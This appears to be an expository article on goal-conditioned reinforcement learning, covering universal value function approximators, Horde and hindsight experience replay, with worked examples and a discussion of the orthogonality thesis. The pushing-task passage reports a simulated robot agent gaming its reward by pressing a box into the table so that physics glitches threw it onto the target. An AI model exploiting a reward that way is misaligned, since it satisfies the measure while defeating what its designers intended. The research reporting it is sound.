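# Goal-conditioned policies, universal value functions and hindsight relabeling: how far a learned skill carries over to new goals

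## Agents that take their goal as an input

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to behave by trial and error. The agent is a program, which sometimes controls a robot. It acts, its environment changes in response, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) described the field as a class of problems rather than a set of techniques. That description still fits, because many different algorithms address the same problem of finding behaviour that collects a lot of reward over time.

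Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single, fixed reward function. A program trained this way to win at chess would have to be trained again if its designers wanted it to lose as fast as possible. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal as input along with its observation of the world, so a user can change the goal without retraining the agent. For example, a robot arm that pushes a box across a table might receive new target coordinates on every attempt.

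Agents that take their goal as an input work, but researchers are still mapping their limits. It is less clear whether these agents have learned a skill that would serve any goal or a collection of skills fitted to the goals they practised. The answer bears on a dispute in philosophy and AI safety about whether an agent's level of ability limits what goals it can have.

### States, rewards and values

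The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, where a state s is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions A. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. They are the physics of the environment, and an agent that knows them has a world model. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step. Last comes the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its worth for every step of delay. The discounted sum

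R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

is the return, and the agent's task is to make the expected return as large as possible.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Most algorithms improve a policy by estimating values. V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy. An agent that has Q* can act well without planning by picking the action with the highest Q* value in each state.

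Q* satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states that might come next. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns this equation into a learning rule. After every step, the agent moves its old estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), where r and s′ are the reward and next state it just observed and γ is the discount factor. Researchers call the method model-free because it never estimates the transition probabilities.

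Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning* that a model-free agent's value function combines the environment's dynamics and the reward's location in one number. If the reward moves, the number is wrong, even though the dynamics have not changed. An agent with an explicit world model could keep the dynamics and plan again, but small errors in a learned model add up over a long plan.

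Q-learning can also learn from actions that a different policy chose, such as a random one or an older, worse one, because its update takes the maximum over next actions. This is called off-policy learning, and it lets an agent reuse old experience. Modern systems store each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a large memory called a replay buffer and train a neural network on random samples from it.

### Adding the goal

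Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, set out the formal version that much later work follows. The goal space G is the set of all goals the agent can receive. Each goal g has a test f_g(s), which equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. A map m(s) takes any state to a goal that the state satisfies. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a starting state and a goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), and the value functions become V(s, g) and Q(s, a, g).

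A goal need not specify the whole state. In the robot experiments in "Hindsight Experience Replay", the state contains the angle and velocity of every joint of the arm, along with the position, rotation and velocity of the objects. The goal is only three coordinates for the box, and f_g(s) = 1 when the box lies within a small tolerance of them. The map m(s) returns the box's current position. At any point in an episode there are therefore two goals, the desired goal g that the agent received and the achieved goal m(s) that its current state satisfies.

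The reward is computed from the test of whether the goal has been met. Andrychowicz and colleagues use −1 for every step on which the goal is unmet and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward. An agent that never reaches the goal receives −1 at every step, so it has nothing to learn from. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the usual alternative, a reward equal to minus the distance between the state and the goal. This is more informative, but someone has to choose the distance measure, and a bad choice can reward the wrong behavior. For example, if a wall stands between the agent and its target, straight-line distance rewards the agent for pressing against the wall.

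Small differences in how rewards and episode endings are defined change what the agent learns to do. A penalty per step favours reaching the goal quickly. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which otherwise keeps the 2017 formulation, the agent receives a reward for every step it spends at the goal and the episode continues after it arrives, so it has to reach the goal and stay there.

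Later arguments rely mostly on two features of the setting. The first is that the goal affects the agent's actions but not the transition probabilities. If the arm pushes the box ten centimetres to the left, the box's response to that push doesn't depend on what the arm was supposed to be doing. Each stored transition can therefore be used to learn about any goal, provided the learning is off-policy. Hindsight experience replay, the algorithm that gives the 2017 paper its title, uses this property.

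The goal can also count as part of the state. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process on pairs (s, g), in which g never changes during an episode. The agent observes g along with s, and a single reward function rewards it for making s match g, so mathematically it doesn't have many goals.

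Papers differ on what G can contain. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal broadly, as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards it. Goals can then include instructions in ordinary language, such as finding a red or a wooden object, and a multi-goal problem is one world with many reward functions. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) follows most of the literature in using a narrower definition, in which goals are desired states or observations. More abstract objectives can be included only if someone can translate them into states, waypoints or properties of a path that a rule can check. Nearly all the evidence concerns state-reaching goals, which have the form "bring the world into this state, or one of these states".

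### A corridor of five cells

A small example shows what the extra input does. An agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, can step left or right. Its goal is one of the cells. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every earlier step. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose it stands in cell 1 and the goal is cell 4. It needs three steps. The first two pay nothing and the third pays 1, discounted twice, so V(1, 4) = 0.9² = 0.81. The same arithmetic fills the whole table, with a dash where the agent is already at its goal:

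| Agent in cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

To act, the agent reads the column for its goal. In cell 2 with goal 4, a step right leads to cell 3, so Q(2, right, 4) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step left leads to cell 1, so Q(2, left, 4) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The agent therefore goes right. If the goal changes to cell 1, the agent reads another column, where stepping left has the higher value, without any learning in between.

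The table holds five separate solutions, one per goal, and an engineer could have produced it by training five ordinary agents and combining their results. Nothing learned for one goal carries over to another. The table also scales badly. A grid of 100 by 100 cells with four actions needs 400 million entries for Q(s, a, g) if any cell can be the goal, and no finite table can list every state and goal of a robot arm, because they vary continuously.

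In practice, a neural network with far fewer parameters than the table has entries must replace it and estimate values for pairs (s, g) that never came up in training. The standard network of this kind is the universal value function approximator. The corridor shows why it is hard to predict how accurate those estimates will be. All twenty numbers in the table follow from a single formula, 0.9 raised to the power |s − g| − 1. A network that learned this formula could also give correct values for a corridor of a thousand cells. Another network could fit the same twenty numbers differently and produce nonsense for cell 6, and its performance on the first five cells would not reveal the problem. Even the right formula can fail, because it assumes that the corridor continues as before. If there were a locked door between cells 5 and 6, the formula would overstate the value of every goal behind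 it.

### Distance tables and demons

Learning for all goals at once predates deep learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, a relative of Q-learning that uses no reward and handles goals that change while the agent is running. DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent begins with action a and acts optimally afterwards, and the agent picks the action with the smallest value. DG satisfies its own version of the Bellman equation. It is 0 if s = g, and otherwise 1 plus the average, over possible next states, of the smallest DG value available there.

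Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a second paper from 1993, explains where the transfer comes from. When the agent steps from s to s′, it can update its estimates for every goal, not just the one it is pursuing, since the step has the same consequences whichever goal the agent had. In the corridor, a single move from cell 2 to cell 3 improves all five columns. The other updates don't help with the current goal, but they help when the goal moves. In that case, DG-learning with all-goals updating needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. Because the gain comes from reusing experience, a cell that the agent has never entered still has no useful column.

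Kaelbling also applied relaxation, a technique from the theory of shortest paths. Dhiman and colleagues give its best-known form, the Floyd–Warshall rule:

D[i, j] ← min( D[i, j], D[i, k] + D[k, j] )

If the known route from i to j is longer than going from i to k and then from k to j, the agent replaces it with the shorter one. An agent that has walked from cell 1 to cell 3 and, on another occasion, from cell 3 to cell 5 can conclude that cell 5 is at most four steps from cell 1 without ever having made the trip. Researchers now call this stitching, and they have not settled whether neural networks do it.

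The memory needed for the table grows with the square of the number of states, so Kaelbling compressed it by hand. The agent kept exact distances only to nearby cells and a few neighbouring landmarks, and for a distant goal it steered towards the next landmark on the way. The test was a small grid where actions often misfired and the goal jumped to a random cell whenever the agent reached it. The compressed version learned faster at first and ran more than three times as fast, but its final routes were somewhat worse.

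*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to a physical robot and a wider class of goals. The system consists of many small learners, called demons. Each demon has its own reward function, policy and value function, and all of them learn off-policy from one shared stream of experience. In one experiment the robot spun left, spun right or stopped, more or less at random, for 100,000 time steps, while eight demons each learned to maximize the reading of a different sensor, such as a magnetometer or a proximity sensor on the robot's tail. All eight reached near-optimal behaviour. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so eight separate runs would take about 200,000 steps, twice as many as the shared stream. The advantage should grow with the number of demons.

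In a further test, the training data contained no goal-directed behaviour. The robot wandered at random for eight and a half hours in a pen with a bright light at one side, and a demon then learned from the recording. When the demon took control, the robot typically turned and drove straight to the light.

Horde therefore shows that a learner can learn to pursue a definite goal from behaviour that has no aim. It does not answer the corridor's question, because somebody had to specify each goal in advance and give it a demon. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) pointed out that value functions that learn separately cannot use what their goals have in common, and proposed a single network for all goals.

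### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's philosophy paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He adds that a combination may be logically possible but still hard to build.

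The thesis comes in two strengths, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates. Under the weak form, for any goal that is achievable at all, an agent that pursues it exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. Under the strong form, such an agent also involves no extra difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Arbital's illustration is paperclips. If rich aliens paid people handsomely for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them, with no blind spot or twist in its reasoning to hold the desire in place. (*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses "weak" and "strong" for something else, namely whether a given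 pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment or in all of them.)

Both forms concern what designs are possible, and Arbital grants that particular architectures may fail to be orthogonal. A trained agent that fails on new goals therefore does not refute the weak form, since some other design might succeed. Success on new goals supports the weak form, but only for goals of that kind.

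Still, a goal-conditioned agent is an understandable example of orthogonality. The constructive arguments for orthogonality rest on formal designs that can be given any goal but need impractical amounts of computing power. People have actually built goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input. When the user changes the goal, the network's weights stay the same and the agent does something different with apparently equal skill, so its ability and its goal appear to be connected only through the input.

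One view is that training gives these agents what it appears to give them, a goal-neutral competence that serves any goal in some class about equally well, whichever goals the agent practised. The agent has learned its environment, and the goal only selects how it uses what it has learned. The rival view is that competence depends on the training goals. The agent has learned to reach the goals it practised and others close to them, and it will accept goals as input that it lacks the skill to reach. The two views predict the same behaviour for practised goals, but different behaviour for goals outside the training range or farther away than any the agent practised. They also differ over whether the agent is pursuing the goal it is given or something that merely coincided with that goal during training. Even if the neutral view survives those tests, it is unclear how much agents given goals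 of the form "reach this state" can show about goals in general.

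## Universal value function approximators

A universal value function approximator (UVFA) replaces the corridor's value table with one function, V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g), that estimates future reward for every state and every goal. Schaul and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2015. They argued that reinforcement learning already relied on neural networks to give similar values to similar states. If goals are places to reach, nearby goals also have similar values, so a network should be able to generalize over goals too.

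A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is "universal" in that it accepts any goal in some set G, with no guarantee that its value estimates are correct. G could contain single states, groups of states, continuous regions or codes for arbitrary reward functions, although most of the 2015 experiments used single states. Horde, an earlier system, had one learner per goal and so grew with the number of goals, whereas the size of a UVFA depends on how complicated the environment is.

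### Two ways to combine a state and a goal

The most direct design is the concatenated network, which joins the numbers describing the state and the goal into one input. An ordinary multilayer network takes this input and outputs a value, combining state and goal information from the first layer on.

The alternative is the two-stream network. One network, φ, turns the state into a short list of n numbers, the state embedding φ(s). Another, ψ, turns the goal into a list of the same length, the goal embedding ψ(g). A simple function h then combines the two lists:

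V(s, g) = h( φ(s), ψ(g) )

In most of the experiments, h is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the network must also estimate the value of actions, φ takes the state and action together, so that Q(s, a, g) = h( φ(s, a), ψ(g) ).

The two-stream design lets an engineer build in prior knowledge of the problem. If goals are themselves states, φ and ψ can share their first layers, which Schaul and colleagues call a partially symmetric architecture. If travel between any two states also takes equally long in both directions, a single network can serve as both φ and ψ. The drawback of the two-stream design is that φ summarizes the state without any information about the goal, so φ(s) must contain everything that any goal might require.

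### Filling gaps in a table

An agent sees only a small share of all possible state-goal pairs. The main technical idea of the 2015 paper is a two-stage method for estimating the values of the rest.

In stage one, the trainer arranges the known values in a table with one row per observed state and one column per observed goal. A low-rank factorization of rank n then fits n numbers to each row and n to each column so that their dot products match the known entries as closely as possible. This stage does not use any features of the states or goals.

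Part of the corridor table shows how this fills in missing pairs. The agent knows four of the six values:

| Agent in cell | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | ? |
| 2 | 0.9 | ? |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Rank 1 is enough here. If cells 1, 2 and 3 get the numbers 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and goals 4 and 5 get 1 and 0.9, the products match all four known entries. They also correctly predict 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729 for cell 1 with goal 5 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for cell 2 with goal 5, although the agent has never combined either cell with that goal.

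This works because every route from the left side of the corridor to cells 4 and 5 passes through cell 3. Discount factors multiply along a route, so the value is the product of one factor for reaching cell 3 and another for going from there to the goal. A doorway between two rooms has the same effect. With 100 starting cells in one room and 100 goals in the next, 200 numbers determine all 10,000 values. Covering the whole corridor takes more than one number per cell, because a cell near the right end is close to goals on the right but far from goals on the left.

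Low rank is still an assumption about the environment. If a hidden passage led from cell 1 to cell 5 in two steps, the true value for that pair would be 0.9, but the factorization would still give 0.729. The mistake would not show in the four known entries, because cell 4 would still be three steps from cell 1. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) studies the general case where training covers the parts but not all their combinations. It proves guarantees for tables in which the contributions of later factors shrink gradually, which is closer to real data. Earlier guarantees required a table that was exactly low-rank, or one in which those contributions dropped off abruptly after a few factors.

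Factorization alone cannot produce an embedding for a goal whose column is empty, because there are no values to fit. Stage two therefore trains φ to predict each state's embedding from the factorization, given a description of the state, and separately trains ψ to do the same for goals. ψ can then compute an embedding for a new goal from its description. An optional third stage fine-tunes both networks together on the values.

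On a small grid world, the two-stage method learned about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values. Schaul and colleagues reported a speedup of 10 to 100 times in their conference slides. The concatenated network cannot use the method because it has no separate embeddings to train.

### How well the 2015 networks handled missing pairs and new goals

Schaul and colleagues began with supervised tests, in which they computed the true values and trained the network on some of them. This let them study generalization separately from the difficulty of learning from reward. To measure policy quality, they had an agent usually take the action with the highest predicted value, but sometimes another, and averaged the discounted reward it collected over all starting states. They normalized this score so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 1.

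One environment is a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The other, Lava World, is a grid with deadly lava squares and doors that teleport the agent to the next room, and the agent observes only the room it is in.

When the researchers factored complete tables, policy quality reached the optimal level at a low rank, while the error in the values kept falling at higher ranks. An agent only needs its values to put the actions in the right order. In cell 2 of the corridor with goal 4, a step right is worth 0.9 and a step left 0.729, so each estimate could be off by 0.08 and the agent would still go right. In the four-room grid, a rank of 3 captured much of the structure. One factor appeared to separate the corners of rooms from their interiors, and the other two together to encode which room a cell was in, which roughly matches the doorway argument. When the researchers hid more and more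 of the table, policy quality declined gradually.

Schaul and colleagues next tested the network on new goals. In a one-room, 7×7 Lava World, they trained it on a random half of the possible goals and tested it on the other half. The network took states and goals as grids of pixels, and each embedding had seven numbers. Its predicted values for the unseen goals were good enough to be useful. This is interpolation, because a random half of a small room leaves almost every test goal next to a training goal. The result therefore shows that ψ varies smoothly between training goals. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) likewise attributes a UVFA's generalization to its network's ability to interpolate.

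Even rough value estimates for new goals can be a useful starting point for further training. In a three-room Lava World, a network already trained on some goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 further samples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 100,000.

### The fourth room

The hardest test in the paper used the four-room grid, with training goals in three of the rooms and test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24% ± 8%, about a quarter of the way from random to optimal.

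Schaul and colleagues nonetheless describe the policy as likely to reach the test goals. Such a policy can still score low, because discounting reduces the score for long routes and the scoring rule makes the agent take some stray steps. The 24% is therefore not a success rate and can't be used to work out exactly how often the agent reached the goals.

The network had some success with goals in the fourth room, even though no training goal lay there, because of two conditions. Goals were represented with the same features as states, and φ and ψ shared their first layers. The training data also included the fourth room's cells as starting states.

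The corridor shows why this helps. Suppose an agent has never had cell 5 as its goal but has often started from there, so it knows the bottom row of the table: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the agent can undo every step, going from cell 1 to cell 5 takes as long as going back, so the missing column for goal 5 has the same values as the row for cell 5. A fully symmetric network has this equality built in. The network in the fourth-room test shared only its first layers between φ and ψ. It could reuse what φ had learned about the features of fourth-room cells, but the upper layers of ψ had never received such a cell as a goal. That probably explains part of the gap between 24% and a perfect score.

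So the fourth-room goals were out of distribution, even though the network had trained on the room's states. It already had information about how the room connected to the rest of the grid, and lacked only examples of aiming for it. An agent that had never entered the room would have had no rows to draw on. This setup favours the view that competence is neutral between goals, yet the network, though far from useless on fourth-room goals, performed much worse on them than it would have on goals it had practised.

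*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) used the same layout, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The agent could again start in any of the four rooms during training. It acted through options, which are sub-behaviours lasting several steps that a higher-level policy selects. With separate embeddings for states, goals, options and actions, the agent reached fourth-room goals in close to the minimum number of steps. A plain two-stream UVFA, which combined state, option and action in one embedding, did much worse. Arora measured steps to the goal and trained on a different kind of value, so the result doesn't change the 24% figure. It does suggest that extrapolation can depend heavily on how a designer divides the inputs among embeddings.

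### Learning from reward

A real agent has no table of true values and has to learn from experience. Schaul and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

In one experiment, the trainer built the table from a trained Horde, with one row per transition and one column per demon, then factored it and trained φ and ψ as before. With 12 demons in a three-room Lava World, the prediction error was 0.4 on 25 unseen goals, compared with 0.6 on the 12 training goals. The approach failed when the demons had less than a certain amount of experience, but above that amount the UVFA matched the true values reasonably well.

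They also applied the method to the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where the player eats pellets in a maze. Each of 150 pellets was a goal, represented by its screen coordinates, and one demon per pellet learned from the screen image. A UVFA built from 29 of these demons then predicted values for five pellets it had not trained on. The predicted value maps closely resembled those learned by the pellets' own demons, including the jump in value between the far left and far right of the screen, where hidden passages connect the two sides. The evidence is a visual comparison on five goals. Schaul and colleagues reported only preliminary impressions of the resulting play, without scores.

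The other approach did without demons. It applied Q-learning directly to the UVFA, with a randomly chosen transition and a randomly chosen goal at every update:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [ r_g + γ_g max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r_g is the reward under goal g, and γ_g is the discount factor, which drops to 0 when the agent reaches g. The update is called bootstrapping because the target on the right contains the network's own estimate for the next state. In a table, a wrong entry affects only the entries that lead to it, but changing one estimate in a network also shifts the estimates for similar states and goals. Those estimates are then used in other targets, so errors can compound. Schaul and colleagues found that training was prone to instability, and that lower learning rates sometimes helped but slowed learning.

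Their other remedy was to replace the dot product with a function of distance:

h(a, b) = γ^‖a − b‖

where ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, as the true values do in these tasks, so estimates cannot run away. The corridor is the simplest case. If each cell's embedding is just its position, h gives 0.9 raised to the power |s − g|, which matches the true value except for a constant factor. In a two-room, 10×10 Lava World, a network of this kind generalized well as long as training covered about a quarter of all state-goal pairs. It did not reach optimal policy quality.

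### What later work kept and replaced

A single network that takes the goal as an input became standard, as did the name, but the two-stage training did not. Researchers mostly moved to training the network directly from transitions, and most of them chose the concatenated network, even though the 2015 experiments had favoured two streams. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) uses concatenation because it is simple and fits easily into different algorithms. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues observed in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) that every goal-representation method they knew of still joins state and goal this way, and called the choice "inherited rather than argued for".

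*Bilinear Value Networks* (Hong, Yang and Agrawal, 2022) objected to the dot product because the goal embedding ψ(g) is the same wherever the agent stands. If there is an obstacle in the way, the best direction towards the goal depends on the agent's position, and only the state embedding can account for that. Hong and colleagues therefore gave the goal network the state as an input too, so that one network represents what an action does and the other represents where to go from the current state. Their version learned faster than the concatenated network on six of eight simulated robot-hand tasks. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) notes that a dot product of two embeddings can approximate any function of a state and a goal. Both points hold, because the approximation may need very long embeddings and Hong and colleagues used embeddings of 16 numbers.

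Other designs also need to summarize a state without knowing the goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes only the state and outputs values for all 512 goals of a survival game at once. Updating every goal on every transition slowed training by only 34%. The network did well on hard goals but could fall behind ordinary UVFA-style networks on easy ones, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to the goal entering late. They got better results by using the all-goals network to teach a UVFA-style one. The all-goals network also has no output for a goal outside its list, so it loses the ability to generalize to new goals that made UVFAs attractive in 2015.

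*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) uses a function related to the 2015 distance function. In a maze, an ordinary multilayer network learned to give high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the far side of a wall. This is the locked-door problem from the corridor, but here the network had data from both sides of the wall. Kang, Kim and Oh instead set V(s, g) to minus the distance between a state embedding and a goal embedding. The two embeddings come from different networks, so the distance can depend on the direction of travel. On a simulated robot-manipulation task, their system succeeded 88% of the time. The same system stayed below 20% with each of three other distance-like designs, so building in some notion of distance is not enough by itself.

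Park and colleagues represent a goal by its column in the table, which contains its distances from every other state, and prove that this is enough information to act optimally. In practice, they learn a dot-product value function by bootstrapping and pass its goal embedding to a separate policy. The embedding improved performance on a range of simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks.

Sakib and colleagues then tested how much of that gain comes from the distances by computing exact columns for simulated mazes and giving them to the policy in place of learned embeddings. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the success rate was 32.2% with the learned embedding, 30.0% with the exact one, and 31.9% with a random code for each cell, which contains no distance information. Adding the same kind of random code to the robot's own position more than doubled the success rate. In these mazes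 the policy seems to use the goal embedding as little more than a label and to have trouble mainly with telling its own possible positions apart. But a random code carries no information about a cell that was never a goal in training, so the experiment covers only trained goals and doesn't show whether structure in the embeddings helps with the fourth room.

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues also kept direct bootstrapping, despite its instability. They extended it, along with the goal input, to an algorithm for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. Choosing goals at random is harder to scale. In a 10×10 grid, a randomly chosen transition will sometimes end at a randomly chosen goal, and the update then contains a reward. In a robot's continuous goal space this almost never happens, so nearly every update carries only the information that the goal was not reached.

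## Hindsight experience replay

Hindsight experience replay (HER) stores each episode twice, once with the randomly chosen goal the agent was given and once as if the agent had been aiming for the place where it ended up. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns little from the miss except that it failed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been a little further to the right.

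### Why sparse rewards defeat ordinary learning

The first test in the 2017 paper is a toy problem. The state is a string of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent receives a random starting string and a random target string, and has n steps to turn one into the other. It gets a reward of −1 for every step on which the strings don't match. Flipping each bit that differs from the target solves the problem, but an untrained network has to learn this rule, and the rewards give it nothing to learn from until it reaches some targets by chance.

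Accidental successes become rare quickly as n grows. An episode of n steps passes through at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible strings. With 13 bits, the chance that an aimless episode includes the target is at most 14 in 8,192, or about 1 in 600, so an agent that plays thousands of episodes will succeed sometimes. With 40 bits, the chance is at most about 1 in 27 billion.

An agent that never succeeds has no basis for preferring one action to another. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.98, so an endless run of −1 rewards is worth −1 / (1 − 0.98) = −50, and Q-learning's value estimates drift towards −50 for every action in every state. They argue that bonuses for visiting new states, a common remedy, would not help because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore.

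The baseline was DQN (deep Q-network), Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. It solved the task only up to 13 bits. Adding relabeling, with a network of the same size, raised this to 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible strings.

### One failed episode, stored twice

A four-bit version shows what changes in the replay buffer. The agent starts at 0000 and its goal is 1110. Counting from the left, it flips bits 2, 4, 2 and 3 in that order, ending at 0011 without reaching 1110. Each entry below gives the state, goal, action, reward and next state, with the reward computed from the next state.

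| Step | Stored with the desired goal | Stored again with the achieved goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0000, 1110, flip 2, −1, 0100) | (0000, 0011, flip 2, −1, 0100) |
| 2 | (0100, 1110, flip 4, −1, 0101) | (0100, 0011, flip 4, −1, 0101) |
| 3 | (0101, 1110, flip 2, −1, 0001) | (0101, 0011, flip 2, −1, 0001) |
| 4 | (0001, 1110, flip 3, −1, 0011) | (0001, 0011, flip 3, 0, 0011) |

The two columns have the same states and actions and differ only in the goal and one reward. That single reward of 0 is enough to start learning, because it marks flipping bit 3 in 0001 as a good action when the goal is 0011. Later updates raise the value of reaching 0001 with that goal, which raises the value of flipping bit 2 in 0101, and the same process continues back to earlier states.

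The relabeled episode is not a good demonstration, because the agent flipped bit 2 and then flipped it back, taking four steps where two would do. Q-learning can drop the detour once other episodes have shown that flipping bit 4 in 0000 leads to 0001, because the fourth transition then completes a two-step route. Simply copying the relabeled episode would copy the detour too. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* contrasts HER, which recomputes the reward and then runs reinforcement learning, with goal-conditioned supervised learning, which imitates relabeled episodes directly. The paper criticizes imitation for replacing the first column with the second, whereas HER keeps both. The agent aimed for 1110 and missed, which is evidence that its actions did not suit that goal, and pure imitation discards that evidence.

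The 50-bit result is also evidence of generalization to unseen goals. No training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁵ possible strings, so nearly every target was new to the agent. To succeed, the network must have learned something close to the rule "flip the bits that differ", which works equally well for every goal. This is a very pure form of goal-neutral competence, but the task is highly favorable to it because every bit works the same way, no bit affects another, and the training targets come from the whole range of strings.

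### The algorithm and what it needs

The full algorithm wraps around an existing learner:

1. Draw a starting state and a desired goal g.
2. Run the current policy, with some random exploration, until the episode ends.
3. For each transition, compute the reward under g and store the transition with g.
4. Choose some additional goals g′, usually ones that the agent achieved in the same episode. For each of them, recompute the reward and store another copy of the transition with g′ in place of g.
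5. Draw random batches from the replay buffer, update the networks, and start again.

In the robot experiments, each cycle consisted of 16 episodes of 50 steps, followed by 40 updates on batches of 128 transitions.

HER has three requirements. First, the learner must be off-policy, because a relabeled episode contains actions that the policy might never choose for the new goal. In the example, flipping bit 2 first made sense for the goal 1110 but not for 0011. Second, the trainer must be able to compute the reward for any pair of state and goal without running another trial. Third, HER needs the map m(s) from states to goals.

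The last two requirements are easy to meet when the goal is a box's position, but harder for other kinds of goals. Matthews and colleagues describe HER as assuming that each state achieves one goal. In their survival game, a single state can satisfy several, such as owning a stone pickaxe and standing next to a furnace. The game also generates a new world for every episode, so returning to an exact state from an earlier episode would be meaningless as a goal.

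Relabeling is legitimate because the environment responds in the same way whatever the goal. Flipping bit 3 in 0001 always produces 0011, so the second copy of the transition is as accurate a record as the first. (Where chance affects the outcome, choosing the goal after seeing the outcome can still bias the value estimates, as *GTRL* (2026) points out.)

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then moved to a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Each action is four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for the gap between its fingers. They set three tasks:

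- **Pushing:** the arm moves a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked, so it can't grasp.
- **Sliding:** the arm hits a puck across a slippery table so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.
- **Pick-and-place:** the arm grasps a box and carries it to a target in the air.

An episode counted as a success if the object finished within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. The base learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which extends Q-learning to continuous actions by training one network to estimate the value of actions and another to choose the actions with the highest estimates. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for novel states led to some progress only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

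The sparse reward needed little tuning, but Andrychowicz and colleagues did add a penalty for overlapping objects. In the pushing task, the agent had learned to press the box into the simulated table so that the contact forces threw it out onto the target.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" also reports experiments with shaped rewards based on the distance between object and target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any task with any version tested. The paper suggests two causes: a shaped reward measures something other than success, which depends on where the object ends up, and it punishes clumsy early attempts. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all. The conclusion applies only to simple, general-purpose shaping, since an engineer who knows a task well can usually write a reward that makes it easy.

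Another experiment used the same target in every episode, and HER still helped a great deal. Surprisingly, learning was faster when the target varied between episodes, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when only one matters. This result fits the idea that practice on one goal builds skill for others, at least when all the goals are positions for the same box on the same table.

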